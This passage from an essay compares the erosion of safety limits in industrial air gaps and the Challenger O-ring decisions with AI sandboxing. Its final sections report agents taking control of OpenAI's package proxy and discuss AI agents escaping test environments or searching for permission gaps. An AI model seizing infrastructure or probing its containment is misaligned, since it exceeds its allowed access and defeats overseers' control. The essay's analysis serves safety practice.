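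The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. In *SCADA Air Gaps*, Byres explains that he objects to the idea of perfect isolation, not to firewalls or one-way devices, and his column accepts that nuclear reactor controls may really be isolated. Both sides also had a commercial interest. Byres worked for Tofino Security, which made industrial firewalls, and the person who replied to him had just joined Waterfall Security Solutions, which made one-way gateways.

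Byres was right about the belief, but separation still reduces exposure, because each link a company removes leaves attackers one fewer route. Separation does harm when people treat it as a reason to stop checking. One-way gateways would suit only some AI work. A sandbox could send its logs out through one, but an agent that needs a software package has to send a request and receive an answer.

### The Space Shuttle's seals

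Two solid-fuel boosters lifted the shuttle off the ground. Each was a stack of steel segments, with two rubber O-rings sealing every joint. Putty shielded the rings from the burning fuel. At ignition, the rising pressure was supposed to push the primary ring into the gap between the segments. The secondary ring was a backup.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported in 1986 that neither NASA nor its contractor Morton Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. The original limit on damage was therefore zero.

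The joint design had known problems before the shuttle first flew. In a 1977 test, the joint opened under pressure when it should have closed, which could stop the secondary ring from sealing. In a 1979 memo, NASA engineers called Thiokol's defence of the design "completely unacceptable", but NASA kept the basic design. The table shows what happened once flights began.

| When | What NASA and Thiokol learned | What they did |
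|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | On the second flight, gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring | They did not raise it at the safety review for the next flight |
| December 1982 to March 1983 | The secondary ring might not work once the joint had opened | NASA stopped classing it as a backup, then waived the rule that required one |
| February 1984 | Gas had damaged rings in two joints on one flight | They calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches and accepted it, because a ring had sealed in the laboratory with 0.095 inches missing |
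| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, gas got past primary rings and heated a secondary ring for the first time | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| June 1985 | After an April flight, a primary ring had lost 0.171 inches and had never sealed | NASA imposed a launch constraint, which a manager then waived for every flight |

The limit of 0.090 inches was about 5% below the damage that a ring had survived in the laboratory. Damage on the April 1985 flight was nearly twice that limit. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, explained that the calculation had assumed the primary ring would seal. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to him that the failure should have cast doubt on the same kind of calculation for the other joints.

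One of the remedies also did harm. Before each flight, technicians pumped air into the joints to check that the rings sealed. They raised the pressure to make the check more reliable, but the air blew holes in the putty that let hot gas through. In the joints around the nozzle, the share of flights with damage rose from 12% to 56% after the first pressure increase and to 88% after the second. Both organisations knew of the connection but prioritised proving that the primary ring could seal.

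### The cold morning

Rubber stiffens in the cold. Thiokol tested how quickly a rubber ring followed a moving metal surface. At 100°F, the ring kept contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

On 27 January 1986, the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol advised against launching with the joints below 53°F. Its managers then reversed that advice over its engineers' objections. The Presidential Commission found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about the original recommendation or the engineers' continuing opposition. The joints were at about 31°F when Challenger took off. A joint in the right booster failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

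That night, managers compared the temperatures of only the flights that had suffered damage and saw no pattern. When the Presidential Commission included the undamaged flights, it counted damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300.

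### Vaughan's explanation and a critic from inside

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance, in which people inside an organisation gradually come to see departures from a safety norm as normal. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* credits her 1996 book with popularizing the term.

Vaughan (2004) explains in *Theorizing disaster* that she began by assuming NASA's managers had broken rules to keep to their schedule. After more than a year of work, she found that the supposed violations followed NASA's procedures. A waiver, for example, was a signed record that engineers had carried out an extra review. The phrase "acceptable risk", which had shocked members of the Commission, also appeared on the charts for other parts of the shuttle, because NASA assumed that some risk would always remain.

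In her account, engineers first treated damage to a ring as a sign of danger. They analysed it, set a numerical limit within which they thought the joint was safe, and recommended flying. When the shuttle returned, that limit became the precedent for the next decision. Managers and engineers mostly agreed on this, including the engineers who later opposed the Challenger launch.

Vaughan gives two reasons why nobody broke the cycle. Tight budgets and a crowded schedule had made safety compromises routine. The organisation's structure also hid how serious the problem was, even though many people knew it existed. Engineers at the lowest level could spend a day arguing over thick packages of charts, but the top review might get two pages and ten minutes.

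Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who most strongly opposed the launch, objected to her account: "You make us sound like puppets." His criticism is serious because, if culture explains every decision, it is hard to say that anybody should have acted differently or to explain the people who did resist.

The documents partly support him. In July 1985, Boisjoly warned Thiokol's head of engineering that a failed joint could mean "loss of human life", and he wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight. Vaughan says NASA managers and engineers would not have read this as a strong warning, because "catastrophe" was an official category covering more than 700 shuttle parts. Vaughan may be right about the word, but the rest of the memo is plainly not routine. In October, another Thiokol manager began a report on the seals with "HELP!" He came to believe the company should stop shipping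 motors until it had fixed the problem, though he admitted he had not told the right people.

The Commission also placed more blame on individuals. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, the Commission concluded that managers there and at Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous and did not tell senior officials.

The best evidence for Vaughan's account came in 2003, 17 years after Challenger, when a piece of foam struck the shuttle Columbia during launch and the damage destroyed it on its return. Foam had been coming off for years. Vaughan quotes the shuttle program's manager, who told reporters a few days after the accident, "We were comfortable with it." By then NASA had new managers and had redesigned the joints, so the people who approved Challenger's launch cannot be the whole explanation.

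Vaughan's account works best for the years up to 1984, when seal damage was occasional and each analysis looked sound. By the summer of 1985, a seal had failed completely, and NASA and Thiokol had test results on cold rubber and a written warning that people might die. Managers may have discounted this evidence because of their organizations' culture, but they were still responsible for doing so.

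### How drift works

The plants and the shuttle followed much the same steps:

1. **Somebody makes an exception for a good reason.** A plant lets a manufacturer diagnose a fault from a distance. NASA accepts slight damage because a test suggests that the ring will still seal.
2. **Nothing visibly goes wrong.** The fault is repaired, or the shuttle lands. The exception has brought a benefit that everybody can see, while the added risk remains invisible.
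3. **The exception becomes the baseline.** People compare the next request with current practice instead of the original limit. NASA's reviews concentrated on problems outside its previous experience, so each new kind of damage attracted less attention once it had happened before.
4. **The record of the original reason fades.** Newcomers inherit the current practice without the argument for the old one, so they can't tell what they would lose by relaxing it further.

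NASA kept plenty of records, but they no longer conveyed the danger. Some documents still listed the secondary ring as a backup long after NASA had withdrawn that classification. An 18-page briefing in February 1985 warned about cold weather, but the one-page version for headquarters omitted that warning.

In December 1985, Thiokol asked NASA to mark the seal problems as closed, although Thiokol's engineers were still looking for a solution. Asked why, the engineer who drafted the request told the Presidential Commission, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January, five days before the launch, the problem was recorded as closed in NASA's tracking system. Mulloy called this an error, but as a result the constraint did not come up as an open item at Challenger's safety review.

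Whole professions can also forget a risk they once knew. ACM DTRAP's *Minding the Air Gap* describes how early computer viruses spread on floppy disks. Once the internet was everywhere, people assumed that a computer without a connection was safe, and they had to learn again from USB drives that it could still be infected.

### What 24 safe flights prove

The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before the Challenger disaster. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared the reasoning behind those launches to Russian roulette, since NASA lowered its standards "because we got away with it last time". Vaughan replied that engineers had relied on tests and analysis as well as luck. But each safe return made them more confident, so it matters how much confidence a safe return could justify.

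Suppose that every flight has the same chance of disaster, *p*, and that flights are independent. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>24</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>24</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/24</sup> ≈ 0.117

The record is therefore compatible with a failure rate of about 12%, or one disaster every eight or nine flights. The true rate could have been much lower, but the safe flights alone were too few to establish that. Ruling out a rate above 1% would have taken about 300 safe flights in a row. At its 1985 pace of nine launches a year, NASA would have needed more than 30 years to fly that many.

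Only four of the flights took place at 63°F or below, and four safe flights are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%. No flight had taken place below 53°F, so the record gave no direct evidence about a launch at 31°F. The damaged rings were much more informative than the safe landings because they showed how close each flight had come to disaster.

By the same arithmetic, 24 evaluations without an escape are weak evidence that a sandbox is secure, even against the model tested.

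### Where the comparison with AI fits

OpenAI's package proxy fits this pattern best. After agents took control of it in July, staff fixed the known flaws but left its route to the internet open. NASA and Thiokol responded similarly to a seal failure in April 1985. They blamed a weak leak check, raised the pressure used in the check, and kept flying with the same joint.

But OpenAI's failure unfolded over about two months, while the shuttle's unfolded over more than four years of flights. OpenAI hasn't published who first approved the proxy's connection or whether an earlier arrangement was stricter. The public record is therefore clearer evidence of a poor response to warnings than of a long decline in standards.

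Irregular's test environments are closer to the industrial plants, because a false belief in their isolation discouraged checks, the kind of harm Byres described. But no published account describes an earlier period when the environments were properly sealed. If they never were, the limit did not erode, and "drift" would be a misleading name for the failure. The remedy would also differ, because Irregular and its customers needed to test the isolation before the first run, while a company worried about drift has to keep testing it afterwards.

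The missed warnings at OpenAI resemble what Vaughan found at NASA. In both cases, staff close to the problem understood it better than the leaders who could have stopped the work. But better reporting might not have stopped the run at OpenAI, since the staff who investigated in June also let it continue.

The comparison with industrial networks and the Space Shuttle does not fit much of the history of AI access. Changes such as giving Codex internet access were deliberate, and people who disagree with them can dispute the stated reasons. Calling these changes normalization of deviance would suggest that nobody noticed them, when the dispute is over whether the benefits justified the risk.

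Anthropic's internal use of Claude is harder to classify. Access that once seemed unacceptable became routine, which closely resembles the third step of drift. But the company also publicly compared the new practice with the old one and defended the change, which NASA did not do with the Shuttle's seals. Outsiders cannot tell whether the same is true of each permission inside the company.

Safety limits can also start to erode after a deliberate decision, as when a programmer writes a broad permission rule for one job and never removes it. The forgotten access may do no harm for years if nothing looks for it. But an AI agent can search for gaps, which an O-ring could not do, so gradual erosion is more dangerous with AI than it was with the shuttle.
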